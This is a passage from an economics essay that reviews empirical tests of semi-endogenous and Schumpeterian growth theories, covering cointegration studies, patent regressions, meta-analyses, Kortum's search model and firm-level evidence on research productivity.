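The result also depends on whether economists measure research effort by the number of researchers or by spending. The share of GDP spent on R&D looks steady partly because of the American space and defence programmes of the 1950s and 1960s. When Ha and Howitt remove those programmes, every measure of intensity rises significantly, and the measures based on researchers no longer pass the stationarity test. They prefer to include military and space research because it accounted for more than half of all R&D in some years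 and helped create the modern computer and aircraft industries.

Even stable research intensity would not refute semi-endogenous theory, because that theory also has a constant share of researchers on a balanced growth path. Schumpeterian studies commonly find that TFP grows faster when research intensity is higher, but a rise in the research share also speeds up growth for a while in a semi-endogenous model. Herzer concludes that the data can reject semi-endogenous theory in favour of Schumpeterian theory only if research effort is cointegrated with the size of the economy but not with TFP.

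### Do TFP and research effort move together?

Ha and Howitt find no cointegration between TFP and any of their three measures of research effort. They also test the hybrid theory by adding the size of the economy. The three series then appear to be cointegrated in most versions, but the estimates imply that κ and φ are both above 1, which the hybrid theory does not allow.

Jakob Madsen reached a similar conclusion in 2008 with data for 21 OECD countries from 1965 to 2004, and for 14 of them back to 1900. According to Herzer, Madsen found strong evidence that research effort is cointegrated with the size of the economy but only weak evidence that it is cointegrated with TFP. Research intensity helped explain TFP growth in most of Madsen's regressions, but the growth of research effort usually did not.

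Ha and Howitt also test how well the two theories forecast TFP. They fit each theory to the years up to 1980, 1985, 1990 or 1995, then predict TFP up to 2000 using the actual figures for later research. The average error is about 8.5% for the semi-endogenous model and 4.4% for the Schumpeterian one, because the semi-endogenous model kept predicting a slowdown that had not happened by 2000. However, ending the test in 2000 favours the Schumpeterian model, because TFP growth was strong in the late 1990s but averaged only about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 in Bloom and colleagues' data.

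Studies with later data have found more support for semi-endogenous theory. Kruse-Andersen (2017), in *Testing R&D-Based Endogenous Growth Models*, uses American data for 1953 to 2014. Research effort is research intensity multiplied by the size of the workforce, so in a semi-endogenous model the level of TFP should be cointegrated with those two series. Kruse-Andersen estimates this relationship in a general model that includes the competing theories as special cases, and rejects the Schumpeterian case. He forecasts that growth in GDP per worker will eventually settle between zero and 1.1% a year.

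The published version, Kruse-Andersen (2023), extends the data to 2018 and again rejects the Schumpeterian case. Its conclusion is a little more cautious because it finds support for several other varieties, including the semi-endogenous one. The estimates consistently point to fishing out.

Herzer's tests also favour semi-endogenous theory. For the United States, they reject the hypothesis of no cointegration between TFP and the number of researchers at the 5% level, but do not reject it between researchers and total employment. The same pattern holds in a panel of 19 countries. If researchers are cointegrated with TFP but not with employment, the hybrid theory fails as well.

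The answer also depends on whether the research process stayed the same, so later data alone do not settle the matter. Saunoris and Payne (2013), in *An empirical note on structural breaks in the U.S. R&D production function*, allow the relationship between research and ideas to shift over time, and their results favour Schumpeterian theory.

### Seventeen studies and six flaws

In a review that appeared in a journal in 2022, Herzer counts 17 studies that test the two theories against each other:

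- Nine support Schumpeterian theory.
- Three support the hybrid theory.
- Three fit none of the theories.
- One is evidence against semi-endogenous theory without being evidence for its rival.
- One supports semi-endogenous theory.

There is less independent evidence than the count suggests. Madsen wrote or co-wrote five of the nine Schumpeterian studies, and the other four use American data. All three hybrid results rely on patents. The 17 studies do not include Kruse-Andersen's.

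Herzer argues that each of the 17 has at least one of six flaws:

1. **Patents as a measure of ideas.** Most of the studies use them, although American patents have grown much faster than productivity since about 1980.
2. **Spurious regressions.** Many studies pay little attention to unit roots, so their statistically significant results may reflect nothing more than shared trends.
3. **Filled-in data.** Some authors draw a smooth line between the years for which they have figures. One study of India had counts of researchers only every ten years between 1950 and 1990. If the true numbers strayed far from the line, the errors can hide a real link between TFP and effort.
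4. **Growth rates without levels.** Many regressions relate TFP growth to the growth of effort. If the levels of the two series are cointegrated, TFP growth also depends on how far TFP is from its long-run level, and leaving this out can make effort look unimportant.
5. **The wrong price index.** Most studies measure effort by R&D spending and adjust it with a general index of prices or wages. Errors in the index then look like changes in research.
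6. **Too few lags.** Research intensity can then appear stationary when it is not.

The third, fourth and fifth flaws make semi-endogenous theory harder to confirm, and the sixth makes Schumpeterian theory easier to confirm. The first two could bias the results either way. Herzer therefore has good reason to distrust the nine-to-one score, though the theory it favors could still be correct.

Herzer's own finding is fragile too. When Herzer replaces the number of researchers with R&D spending adjusted by the GDP price index, the data support neither theory. Herzer blames the price index, and the objection is sound because a general price index does not remove the growth of researchers' real wages. But the evidence for semi-endogenous theory in these data still depends on measuring effort by headcount.

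### How TFP corrects deviations

If TFP and effort are cointegrated, TFP must tend to return to its long-run level whenever it strays, or effort must adjust instead. An error-correction model measures how quickly this happens. In simplified form, Herzer's version is

change in ln A = constant − a·(ln A − r·ln I) + short-run terms

where the bracket is last year's deviation and a is the share of it that TFP corrects in a year. Herzer first estimates r directly from the long-run relationship, then inserts it and estimates a.

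Herzer interprets a as 1 − φ. To estimate λ, Herzer rewrites the deviation as ln I − (1/r)·ln A and interprets its coefficient as λ.

| | United States | 19 other OECD countries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a deviation corrected each year, a | 0.344 | 0.070 |
| φ, as Herzer reads it | 0.656 | 0.930 |
| λ, as Herzer reads it | 0.129 | 0.012 |
| r, calculated as λ/(1 − φ) | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| r, estimated directly by two methods | 0.374 and 0.380 | 0.168 and 0.155 |

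The close agreement between the calculated values of r and the direct estimates does not confirm those estimates. The second form of the deviation is the first multiplied by −1/r, so its coefficient must equal a·r. For the United States, this is 0.344 × 0.374 = 0.129, and dividing 0.129 by 0.344 returns the r that Herzer put in at the start.

The American estimate of r is for Hicks-neutral technology and counts only American researchers, so it is comparable with the 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues' data. The panel estimate of 0.17 measures something different, and is probably too low as a measure of what research achieves for the countries together. To deal with shocks that countries share, Herzer subtracts each year's average across countries, which also removes any research benefit that reaches every country at once.

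### Using the growth rate in place of its logarithm

Herzer's values of φ and λ have a more serious problem. The law of motion explains the logarithm of the growth rate, but Herzer, like many authors in this literature, puts the growth rate itself on the left side of the regression. The change is convenient because TFP falls in some years, and a negative growth rate has no logarithm. It also changes what the coefficients mean:

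1. The law of motion in logarithms is ln g_A = ln θ − β·ln A + λ·ln I.
2. When growth is close to its average g, ln g_A is approximately ln g + (g_A − g)/g.
3. Substituting this into step 1 and multiplying by g gives g_A ≈ constant − gβ·ln A + gλ·ln I.

The coefficients are therefore −gβ and gλ, not −β and λ. Dividing one by the other cancels g, so the estimate of r is unaffected, but the separate estimates of β and λ are scaled by g.

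The distortion is large because g is small. In an economy with β = 3.2 (so φ = −2.2), λ = 1 (no duplication) and average TFP growth of 1% a year, the coefficients would be −0.032 and 0.01. Someone who read them as exponents would report a φ of 0.968 and a λ of 0.01, and would wrongly conclude that existing knowledge helps research almost as much as in Romer's model and that duplication wastes nearly all extra effort.

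Herzer draws a similar conclusion from the estimates of λ, attributing them to strong duplication, especially outside the United States. But if TFP grew by an average of 1% a year, the panel estimates would imply a λ of about 1.2 and a φ of about −6. Madsen's estimates of λ, mostly below 0.04, come from the same kind of regression. At a growth rate of 1.5%, a coefficient of 0.01 on research intensity corresponds to a λ of 0.67.

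The same mistake appears when the length of a period changes. If TFP corrects 34.4% of a deviation each year, 65.6% remains after one year and 12% after five. An economist with observations every five years would therefore report a φ of about 0.12 instead of 0.656, although a parameter of the research process should not depend on how often the data are recorded.

Dividing by g does not make the American estimates plausible either. With growth of 1%, they imply a λ of about 13, so 10% more researchers would more than triple the flow of new ideas. The error-correction model is probably capturing the effects of recessions. Measured TFP drops when firms leave workers and machines partly idle, and recovers when demand returns. Herzer expects the business cycle to have little effect on this coefficient, but the estimate implies that half of any deviation disappears in less than two years, compared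 with more than 20 years in the economy with β = 3.2.

Ha and Howitt also use the growth rate in their cointegration tests, but they multiply the whole expression by an unknown factor. Only the ratio between the exponents is then meaningful, and that ratio is all that can be estimated from the approximation.

### What 35 to 70 yearly observations can distinguish

Herzer uses 34 yearly observations for the United States, Ha and Howitt about 50, and Kruse-Andersen up to 66. Romer's model predicts such a large change in growth that these samples are enough to reject it unless λ is very small.

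The slow correction that semi-endogenous theory predicts is much harder to detect. With β = 3.2 and average growth of 1.4%, TFP closes about 4.5% of a gap each year, so the deviation has a ρ of 0.955. The standard error of an estimate of ρ is approximately √((1 − ρ²)/T), where T is the number of years.

| Years of data | Standard error of ρ | Distance from 0.955 to 1, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
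| 35 | 0.050 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 0.042 | 1.1 |
| 70 | 0.035 | 1.3 |

It would take roughly 170 years of data for the distance to reach two standard errors, and tests for unit roots and cointegration usually require more than that. Tests on most samples of this length should therefore fail to find cointegration, as Ha and Howitt's did, even if semi-endogenous theory were exactly right. Ha and Howitt acknowledge that their tests are not decisive, partly because they have so few observations. A panel of countries adds observations, but it adds less information than the same number of independent observations would, because countries share recessions and ideas.

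The data give a more precise estimate of r, because r depends mainly on trends. Herzer's estimate of 0.374 for the United States has a standard error of only 0.012. Both series rise steadily for 34 years, so the ratio of their slopes can be estimated quite precisely, much as in the quick estimate from two growth rates. But the standard error is valid only if the model is correct and headcount is the right measure of effort. Adjusting for talent or counting foreign researchers can change the estimate of r by far more than 0.012.

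Ha and Howitt's simulations illustrate how little can be learned about φ and λ separately from the same data. They fit the law of motion itself, without replacing the logarithm, to American TFP from 1953 to 2000. The best semi-endogenous fit has φ = −4.9 and λ = 1, which means that each advance makes the next much harder and researchers do not duplicate one another's work. Its typical error is 4.35%, compared with 4.49% for the Schumpeterian model and 4.67% for a straight line with constant growth and no research data. When they require the simulated path to pass through the actual figures for 1953 and 2000, the best semi-endogenous fit moves to φ = 1 and λ = 0.07, which means that past advances cause no slowdown and extra researchers add almost nothing.

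## Separating the effect of existing knowledge from that of duplicated work

A small change in Ha and Howitt's procedure moved φ from −4.9 to 1 because American technology and research effort have both grown fairly smoothly. In the law of motion, the growth rate depends on −β·ln A + λ·ln I. When both series grow at constant rates, this sum stays constant for every pair of exponents with the same ratio r = λ/β. If r is 0.32, a λ of 1 with a φ of −2.1 fits smooth growth exactly as well as a λ of 0.25 with a φ of 0.22.

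Erdil and colleagues give a rule of thumb for how much information is lost when ln A and ln I both follow smooth trends. If their correlation is ρ, n observations are worth only n·(1 − ρ²) for estimating the two exponents separately. In Bloom and colleagues' American data ρ is 0.974, so 67 years of data are worth about three. The loss does not affect the estimate of the ratio r.

### What a jump in effort would reveal

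An economist can estimate λ and β separately only if research effort departs from its trend. If effort doubled overnight, technology would have no time to change, so the immediate rise in growth would depend only on λ. As technology then rose above its old path, growth would fall back, and the economist could estimate β from the speed of that fall.

Research effort has rarely departed from its trend by enough to help separate the two effects. The number of American researchers declined in the late 1960s and early 1970s, probably because the government cut spending on space research. But with TFP growth of 1.5% a year, even a 10% cut in research effort would lower growth only to 1.35% if λ is 1 and to 1.42% if λ is 0.5. Ordinary year-to-year swings in TFP growth are much larger than either change.

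Estimates of λ can also be biased because firms expand research when a field looks promising. A rise in effort may then coincide with unusually easy discoveries, which makes the estimate too high. The standard remedy is an instrumental variable, which affects technology only by changing research effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one in their study of a chess program but found none convincing.

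The split between the exponents matters most for forecasts in which effort rises suddenly. Suppose r is 0.32, technology grows by 1% a year, and research effort jumps a hundredfold and then resumes its old growth rate. The law of motion gives the following results.

| | λ = 0.75, β = 2.34 | λ = 0.4, β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of research just after the jump, compared with before | 32 times | 6 times |
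| Technology after 1 year, compared with no jump | 1.26 times | 1.05 times |
| After 10 years | 2.35 times | 1.47 times |
| After 50 years | 3.75 times | 2.70 times |
| Eventually | 4.37 times | 4.37 times |

Technology eventually grows by the same factor, 100^0.32, in both economies, because that factor depends only on r. But in the first decade it grows 135% in one and 47% in the other.

Some AI forecasts involve such a change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that global research effort is growing by less than 5% a year, and argues that the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. Once AI and human cognitive labour are similar in size, research effort would abruptly start growing faster. An economist who knew r precisely but not λ could say little about the first years after that.

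### Regressions on patents

Many economists have tried to estimate the exponents by regressing the logarithm of new patents on the logarithms of the existing patent stock and of research effort. The coefficient on the stock is φ, and the coefficient on effort is λ.

In 2000, Michael Porter and Scott Stern separated the effect of existing knowledge from that of duplicated work using a panel of OECD countries. They related each country's new patents to its own stock of patents and found a φ of 1, the value in Romer's model.

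Abdih and Joutz (2006), in *Relating the Knowledge Production Function to Total Factor Productivity*, use American data for 1948 to 1997. They count patent applications by American inventors as new knowledge. For the existing stock they add up all applications in the United States, including those by foreigners, and subtract 15% a year. Using a method that looks for several cointegrating relationships at once, they find two:

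- ln(new patents) = 1.44·ln(patent stock) + 0.21·ln(researchers) − 0.023·(years)
- ln(TFP) = 0.11·ln(patent stock) + 0.009·(years)

In the first equation φ is 1.44 with a standard error of 0.06, so existing knowledge helps researchers even more than Romer assumed. When Abdih and Joutz count only American patents in the stock, φ falls to 1, as in Porter and Stern's panel. They attribute the difference to the larger stock giving researchers more knowledge to draw on.

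The λ of 0.21 means that doubling the number of researchers would raise the flow of patents by 16%. Abdih and Joutz see this as support for Jones's view that researchers duplicate one another's work.

In the second equation, the patent stock has little effect on productivity. Doubling the stock raises TFP by about 8% (Abdih and Joutz round this up to 10%), and the effect is not statistically significant. The stock grew by 1.9% a year, so it accounts for only 0.2 percentage points of the 1.4% annual growth in TFP. An unexplained time trend accounts for most of the rest. When Abdih and Joutz leave patents out, they find no cointegration between TFP and the number of researchers.

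Abdih and Joutz conclude that researchers learn a great deal from earlier discoveries, but that new knowledge spreads slowly into production. They think Jones was wrong to infer weak knowledge spillovers from the weak link between the number of researchers and TFP growth. They suspect that the surge in American patents after 1985 had not fully affected productivity by 1997, when their data end.

But the high φ depends heavily on the time trend in the first equation, which is a 2.3% annual fall in new patents when the stock of knowledge and the number of researchers are held fixed. Abdih and Joutz, following Zvi Griliches, attribute this fall to inventors patenting fewer of their inventions as dealing with the patent system became more expensive. It could equally have happened because inventions became harder to find. On average, new patents grew by 1.7% a year, the stock of knowledge by 1.9%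 and the number of researchers by 4.3%. Without the trend, and with λ still at 0.21, these growth rates would fit a φ of about 0.4.

Patent regressions have another weakness, because they measure the stock of knowledge as a running total of past patents. If a change in the law leads inventors to file twice as many applications for the same research, the flow of new patents doubles at once and the stock eventually doubles too. In a regression, this one-for-one rise is counted as knowledge spillovers, which pushes the estimate of φ towards 1. Adam Jaffe and Josh Lerner argue that American courts made patents easier to obtain after 1982. Abdih and Joutz reply that much of the later surge in patents was real, citing a boom in new high-technology firms and better management of research. They also include a separate variable for the years after 1985, which removes a one-time jump in filings but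 not the resulting growth in the stock.

### Averages over many studies

In a meta-analysis, *Spillovers in the production of knowledge*, Neves and Sequeira (2018) combined estimates of φ from many studies and tested which features of a study affect its estimate. The average estimate was clearly above zero and close to, but below, 1. An earlier version, *The Production of Knowledge* (Neves and Sequeira, 2017), reports a confidence interval for the average that extends above 1, so Romer's value of 1 remains possible.

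The same two economists published a companion meta-analysis of λ in 2020, which Erdil and colleagues cite as evidence of fairly strong diminishing returns. The average λ is about 0.2, which means a hundredfold increase in effort would speed up research only 2.5-fold. The two economists also find some evidence of publication bias, the tendency of statistically significant results to be published more often than others.

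The results vary with how economists did the research:

| Feature of the study | Estimates of φ | Estimates of λ |
|---|---|---|
| Includes knowledge or links from abroad | Higher | Higher |
| Covers only rich countries | Lower | Lower |
| Uses instrumental variables | Lower | Higher |
| Measures existing knowledge by patents | Higher | – |
| Measures research effort by labour | – | Higher |

The third row is a reason to doubt both averages. Errors in measuring effort push an ordinary estimate of λ towards zero, and the estimate of φ may then include part of the effect of researchers' work. A good instrument corrects this, so the true λ may be above 0.2 and the true φ may be further below 1 than the average.

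Calculating r from the two averages would also be a mistake. "Close to 1" is too vague a value for φ, because with λ at 0.2, r is 1 if φ is 0.8, 2 if φ is 0.9 and 4 if φ is 0.95. The result would also mostly describe patents, whose growth is a poor guide to TFP growth.

### Why patents and TFP give different values of φ

Bloom and colleagues' results imply a φ of about −2, which seems to contradict the meta-analysis. But the two figures describe different outputs. Suppose the patent stock P follows the law of motion with its own β, written β_P, and TFP rises with the patent stock:

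1. Patents follow (dP/dt)/P = θ·P^(−β_P)·I^λ.
2. TFP is A = P^σ, so it grows σ times as fast as the patent stock, and P = A^(1/σ).
3. Substituting for P gives (dA/dt)/A = σθ·A^(−β_P/σ)·I^λ.

Both outputs have the same λ, but β for TFP is β_P divided by σ. Abdih and Joutz estimate σ at about 0.1 in their second equation, so β is ten times as large for TFP as for patents. This is because TFP rises by only 7% when the patent stock doubles, so the same increase in difficulty occurs over a much smaller improvement in TFP.

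| φ for patents | φ for TFP, if σ is 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | −2 |
| 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 |

Bloom and colleagues' φ of −2 also assumes that λ is 1. Dividing the average growth rates in their data since 1948 gives an r of 0.27. If λ is 0.2, as in the meta-analysis, β for TFP is then about 0.7 and φ is about 0.3. With σ at 0.1, the matching φ for patents is about 0.93, which is close to 1 but below it. The two literatures can therefore both be right. The agreement is only rough, because the standard error of σ is 0.14, larger than the estimate itself. (Herzer's φ of 0.656 for American TFP does not belong in this comparison, because it comes from a regression on the growth rate instead of its logarithm.)

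No value of σ can reconcile a φ of exactly 1 for patents with falling research productivity in TFP, because β is then zero, and dividing it by σ still gives zero. Porter and Stern's result and the 1.44 need another explanation. For example, patent filings may have grown faster than inventions, or patents may add less to productivity than they once did.

### Kortum's search model

Samuel Kortum's 1997 paper *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* gives one reason φ may be below 1 even if researchers remain equally capable. Kortum treats research as a search for better production techniques. Each attempt yields a technique of random quality, and a firm uses it only if it is better than the best one already known.

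If every attempt draws from the same distribution, the chance that the next one sets a record is about 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 attempts and 1 in 2,000 after 2,000, so researchers must make twice as many attempts to get the same number of record-breaking inventions. If research effort grows exponentially, the total number of attempts grows at the same rate, and the flow of these inventions stays constant. This could explain why patent counts changed little for much of the twentieth century while the number of researchers rose.

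The effect on technology depends on how common very good techniques are. In a simple version of the model, the chance that an attempt yields a technique better than z is z^(−α), where α is a positive constant:

1. After K attempts, the best technique has a quality of roughly K^(1/α), so A = K^(1/α).
2. Each unit of effort is one attempt, so K grows by I per unit of time.
3. Differentiating gives dA/dt = (1/α)·A^(1−α)·I.

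This is the law of motion with λ = 1 and φ = 1 − α, so φ is below 1 for every possible α. It also means that β equals α and r equals 1/α. If β is about 3.1, as Bloom and colleagues estimate, doubling the quality of the existing technique would make an attempt 8.6 times less likely to beat it.

If very good techniques are rarer than this, returns fall faster. For example, with an exponential distribution, each doubling of the total number of attempts adds a fixed amount to A. This pattern would reconcile Philippon's linear TFP growth with rising research effort.

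In this simple version, existing knowledge only raises the standard a new technique has to beat. If past discoveries also helped researchers look in better places, φ would be higher. The model shows how φ could be negative without any decline in talent or institutions, but α still has to be estimated from data.

### Estimating both exponents from TFP

Erdil and colleagues set out three ways to estimate the exponents together. All of them start from the solution of the law of motion between two dates, t₁ and t₂:

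A(t₂)^β − A(t₁)^β = β·θ·∫I^λ dt

The integral adds up research effort, adjusted for duplication, between the two dates. Each pair of dates gives one equation. The law has three unknowns (θ, β and λ), so an economist needs A at at least four dates, even if the data contain no noise.

**Linear regression.** Over short periods the solution is close to

ln(growth rate of A) = ln θ − β·ln A + λ·ln I + error

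and ordinary regression software can estimate it. The method requires A to rise in every period. American TFP fell between 1976 and 1983, so Erdil and colleagues do not use the regression for these data. Longer periods would avoid negative growth rates, but the approximation needs periods short enough for effort to stay nearly constant within each one.

**Maximum likelihood.** This method allows TFP to fall, because it includes random shocks in the law of motion itself. In the version that Erdil and colleagues use for the United States, extra research acts like extra time. If effort rises enough to quadruple expected progress in a year, the typical size of the random shock only doubles. The estimation then has four steps:

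1. Choose trial values for β, λ, θ and the size of the shocks.
2. For each year, use TFP and research effort to calculate how probable the next year's TFP would be under those values.
3. Multiply the probabilities for all 66 pairs of years.
4. Repeat with other values until the product is as large as possible.

They measure the uncertainty by repeating the whole estimation on 100 artificial samples (bootstrapping). They warn that the assumed form of the shocks can change the estimates substantially.

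**Bayesian estimation.** The economist starts with a prior, which states how plausible each value of the parameters is before seeing the data. Multiplying the prior by the probability from step 3 gives an updated distribution, the posterior. This method works even with fewer observations than unknowns, so Erdil and colleagues reserve it for fields with very little data. Their usual prior is deliberately vague, with a median of 1 for both β and λ and a 90% probability that r lies between 0.027 and 37.5.

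Putting a prior on λ does not make smooth trends more informative about it. If the data determine only the ratio, the posterior for λ will look much like the prior, and β will follow from dividing λ by r. Comparing the posterior with the prior shows how much the data contributed.

Erdil and colleagues applied maximum likelihood to Bloom and colleagues' figures for 1948 to 2014, with these results:

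| | Estimate | Bootstrap standard error |
|---|---|---|
| β | 5.42 | 2.51 |
| λ | 1.33 | 0.82 |
| r | 0.245 | 17.4 |
| r, using only samples in which λ is positive | 0.251 | 0.056 |

The estimate of β implies a φ of −4.4, but the range within two standard errors is −9.4 to 0.6. The corresponding range for λ is −0.3 to 3.0. The data are therefore compatible with no duplication or almost any degree of it.

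The standard error of r is 17.4 because calculating r involves dividing by β, which can be close to zero. In theory, the standard error is infinite. When the samples with a negative λ are excluded, r is fairly precise and close to 0.27, the ratio of the two growth rates over the same years (1.41/5.15). It is somewhat below the 0.32 that Bloom and colleagues' own method gives.

### When effort seems to have no effect

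If λ is zero, research effort has no effect on technology. Erdil and colleagues think researchers should at least be able to reject this possibility before using an input measure for predictions. For American TFP, λ = 0 cannot be rejected. The p-value is 0.13, meaning that if effort had no effect, letting λ vary would still improve the fit by at least this much about 13% of the time. The estimate of λ was negative in 6 of the 100 bootstrap samples. Erdil and colleagues report that input measures in many other fields also fail the test, although effort passes it in their chess data.

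If a leading measure of research effort cannot clearly explain TFP better than a model with no research in it, comparing how well headcounts, deflated spending and talent-adjusted series fit the TFP data is unlikely to show which of these similar measures is right.

Erdil and colleagues conclude that the American data do not particularly support the idea that more researchers drove TFP growth, and that anyone who believes it needs independent reasons. They also think the result strengthens Guzey and colleagues' objections to Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort. They accept that the estimate of r, about 0.32, should be reliable if λ is 1, or at least well above zero.

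However, failing to reject zero is not evidence that λ is zero. The estimate of 1.33 is 1.6 standard errors from zero but only 0.4 from 1, so the data fit Bloom and colleagues' assumption that λ is 1 better than they fit a model without research. With a standard error of 0.82, the test would reject zero in only about 23% of samples if λ were 1, and in about 9% if λ were 0.5.

Anyone who uses the American estimate of r is therefore assuming that research raises TFP, and the time series alone cannot justify that assumption. Data on firms provide a better test, because firms' research budgets do not all rise together.

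## Checking the aggregate result against firms and countries

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) tests whether R&D raises productivity by comparing manufacturing firms that spent more on it with others in the same industry, using US Census Bureau records from 1976 to 2018. It matches each firm's R&D spending with the TFP of its factories a year later. Doubling R&D was associated with 0.7% higher TFP in 1977–1991 and 1.3% higher in 2008–2018.

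Firms that are already productive may simply spend more on research, so another estimate compares each factory with itself over time. In that comparison, doubling R&D went with 0.7% more output from the same inputs in 2008–2018, but with no detectable gain before 1992. The evidence that research raises productivity is therefore fairly good for recent decades and weaker for earlier ones.

These gains are far smaller than the 25% that an r of 0.32 implies for a doubling of all research. They include only what a firm gains over other firms from its own research, because comparing firms leaves out the benefit of knowledge that every firm can use. Firm data therefore cannot replace the aggregate estimate of r.

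But they can help explain why aggregate research productivity fell. Researchers may be finding fewer ideas, or each idea may be adding less to growth, and the aggregate ratio of growth to effort combines the two.

### Firms in the United States, Germany and China

Bloom and colleagues apply their calculation to listed American firms from 1980 to 2015. They cannot observe a firm's ideas, so they use growth in sales, stock-market value, employment or sales per worker. Sales and employment are reasonable choices because a firm with a better product usually expands, whereas competition for workers tends to keep sales per worker similar across firms.

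The firm-level check divides each firm's average growth over a decade by its effective number of researchers. To be included, a firm needs data for two decades in a row, with at least three years of growth figures and positive average growth in each. The check leaves out 2008 and 2009 because of the financial crisis.

In *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, Boeing and Hünermund (2020) apply nearly the same rules to German firms of all sizes and to Chinese listed firms. The table shows results for two of the output measures. The American figures cover firms observed in three decades.

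| Firms | Period | Output | Number of firms | Yearly growth of effort | Yearly change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1980–2015 | Sales | 469 | 6.7% | −11.1% |
| United States | 1980–2015 | Sales per worker | 337 | 2.4% | −4.5% |
| Germany | 1992–2017 | Sales | 1,121 | 3.8% | −7.8% |
| Germany | 1992–2017 | Sales per worker | 966 | 1.5% | −2.4% |
| China | 2001–2019 | Sales | 516 | 21.4% | −27.3% |
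| China | 2001–2019 | Sales per worker | 480 | 21.0% | −23.1% |

Averaged over all measures, research productivity fell by about 9% a year in the United States, 5.2% in Germany and 23.8% in China. Miyagawa and Ishikawa also report a decline in Japan. The Chinese figure mostly reflects a very large expansion of research from a low base, and Boeing and Hünermund warn against extrapolating it. Between 2010–2014 and 2015–2019, the Chinese decline was only 7.3% a year.

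The American firms have a higher r than the whole economy, even though their research productivity fell faster. With the rough correction for graduates' falling talent, Bloom and colleagues report a β of 1.0 for sales, 0.8 for stock-market value and 1.7 for employment, compared with 2.5 for the whole economy. The corresponding values of r are 1.0, 1.25 and 0.59, compared with 0.40. The firms' values are higher because their sales grew by about 10% a year. A firm can grow that fast by taking customers from other firms, but the whole economy cannot, so none of the firms' values is an r for technology.

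### How the choice of firms affects the decline

Nearly all of the fall in research productivity in the national data comes from rising effort, whereas much of the fall in the firm data comes from slower growth. American firms' research productivity fell by 11.1% a year on the sales measure while their effort grew by 6.7%, so the growth rate of their sales must have shrunk by about 4.4% a year, compared with 4.0% for German firms.

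The ageing of firms could produce this pattern. Suppose every successful firm grows by 20% a year with 100 researchers in its first decade, and by 8% a year with 250 researchers in its second. Research productivity then falls by a factor of about six within each firm. But if firms founded ten years later repeat the same history, research productivity at a given firm age has not changed.

Bloom and colleagues' rules select firms that lasted long enough to age in this way. In one check, they keep firms with shrinking sales and count any growth below 1% as 1%. This doubles the number of firms and gives a decline of 10.3% a year instead of 11.1%, so leaving out shrinking firms does not explain the result. But the check still includes only firms that survived for three decades. The German sample is also highly selective, since at most 1,317 of 64,902 firms had enough data for any one measure.

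Mergers can have a similar effect. If a firm buys a rival of the same size, its sales and research staff double at once. Sales growth then returns to its usual rate, but the firm has twice as many researchers, so its measured research productivity is half what it was before the merger.

Growing firms may also spread their researchers over more products, as in the Schumpeterian explanation, and sales data for the whole firm cannot rule this out.

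Listed firms have become less representative too. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) find in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that listed firms' share of American patents fell from 63% to 55% between the late 1970s and the 2010s. Over the same period, patents per dollar of R&D fell among listed firms but rose among American firms in general.

### More patents per research dollar

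Fort and colleagues match patents to Census records of nearly all American private employers from 1977 to 2021. To see where research productivity fell, they study the step from research to patents separately from the step from patents to growth.

They find that inflation-adjusted R&D spending rose by a factor of 2.9 while patents per dollar of R&D rose by about 50%. Patents would probably show a larger rise relative to R&D if spending were divided by researchers' wages instead of consumer prices, because wages have grown faster. Citations from other firms' patents also rose relative to R&D.

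Breakthrough patents are those whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. They surged with personal computers and the internet and then fell back, though they also ended higher relative to R&D. But this measure compares each patent with others from the same year, so it would miss a decline in novelty common to all patents.

Individual firms' patenting also became more responsive to research. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D by 10% obtained about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s such a firm obtained nearly 5% more. Because the official R&D surveys concentrate on large manufacturers, Fort and colleagues repeat the test using the payroll of research laboratories, of professional and management offices, and of whole firms. With these measures, the response is generally flat or rising over time.

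Another test is whether firms obtain fewer patents than their research spending would predict. Only 2 of 18 versions show a significant long-run decline, but one of them is the most direct comparison, between patents granted and R&D spending.

That decline is hard to interpret because its size depends on the units used to measure R&D spending. For a firm with an accumulated R&D stock of $10 million, raising the estimated elasticity from 0.26 to 0.48 multiplies the R&D term in the equation by 1.7 if the stock is measured in millions of dollars, and by 7.6 if it is measured in thousands. If the firm's number of patents is constant, the term for everything else has to fall by the same factor.

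None of this contradicts Bloom and colleagues' finding, because Fort and colleagues measure new patents per dollar, not percentage growth per unit of effort.

If new patents per dollar of research rise by half while the total stock of patents triples, each dollar produces half as much percentage growth in the stock as before. With λ equal to 1, this implies a β of 0.63 and a φ of 0.37 for patents. Constant percentage growth still requires more research, even though each dollar yields more new patents.

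Fort and colleagues recognise that a larger flow of patents does not guarantee faster growth in the stock. They report that the growth rate of the national patent stock rose, and they take this as further evidence that ideas are not getting harder to find. But R&D nearly tripled, so the growth rate would also have had to nearly triple to keep research productivity constant in Bloom and colleagues' sense.

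### Growth with and without new patents

Fort and colleagues examine the step from patents to growth by comparing five-year growth in each firm's sales per worker with growth in its patent stock, adjusting for the firm's size and age. An extra 10 percentage points of growth in the patent stock was associated with an extra 1.2 points of growth in sales per worker in 1977–1982 and an extra 3.7 points in 2012–2017.

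The decline was in the growth that the firms' own patents do not explain. The next table, from a similar calculation for total sales, shows how much of patenting firms' growth the equation attributes to their patents, to changes in employment and to everything else.

| Period | Growth in sales over five years | From patents | From employment | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1982–1987 | 12% | 4 | 1 | 8 |
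| 1992–1997 | 11% | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15% | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10% | 3 | −1 | 8 |
| 2007–2012 | −6% | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6% | 2 | 5 | −1 |

The last three columns are in percentage points and may not add up because of rounding. Between 1977 and 2017, patents account for about 27% of the firms' growth. These are correlations, so some of the growth credited to patents may have come from other strengths of the firms that obtained them.

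The contribution from patents shows no clear upward trend, although real R&D nearly tripled. This is partly because the method gives a firm's first patent the highest possible growth rate, so later patents must show slower growth. The table shows that patents kept contributing to growth while the contribution of other factors disappeared. It still does not show that today's research spending produces as much growth per dollar as it did in the 1980s.

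### Possible reasons for the missing growth

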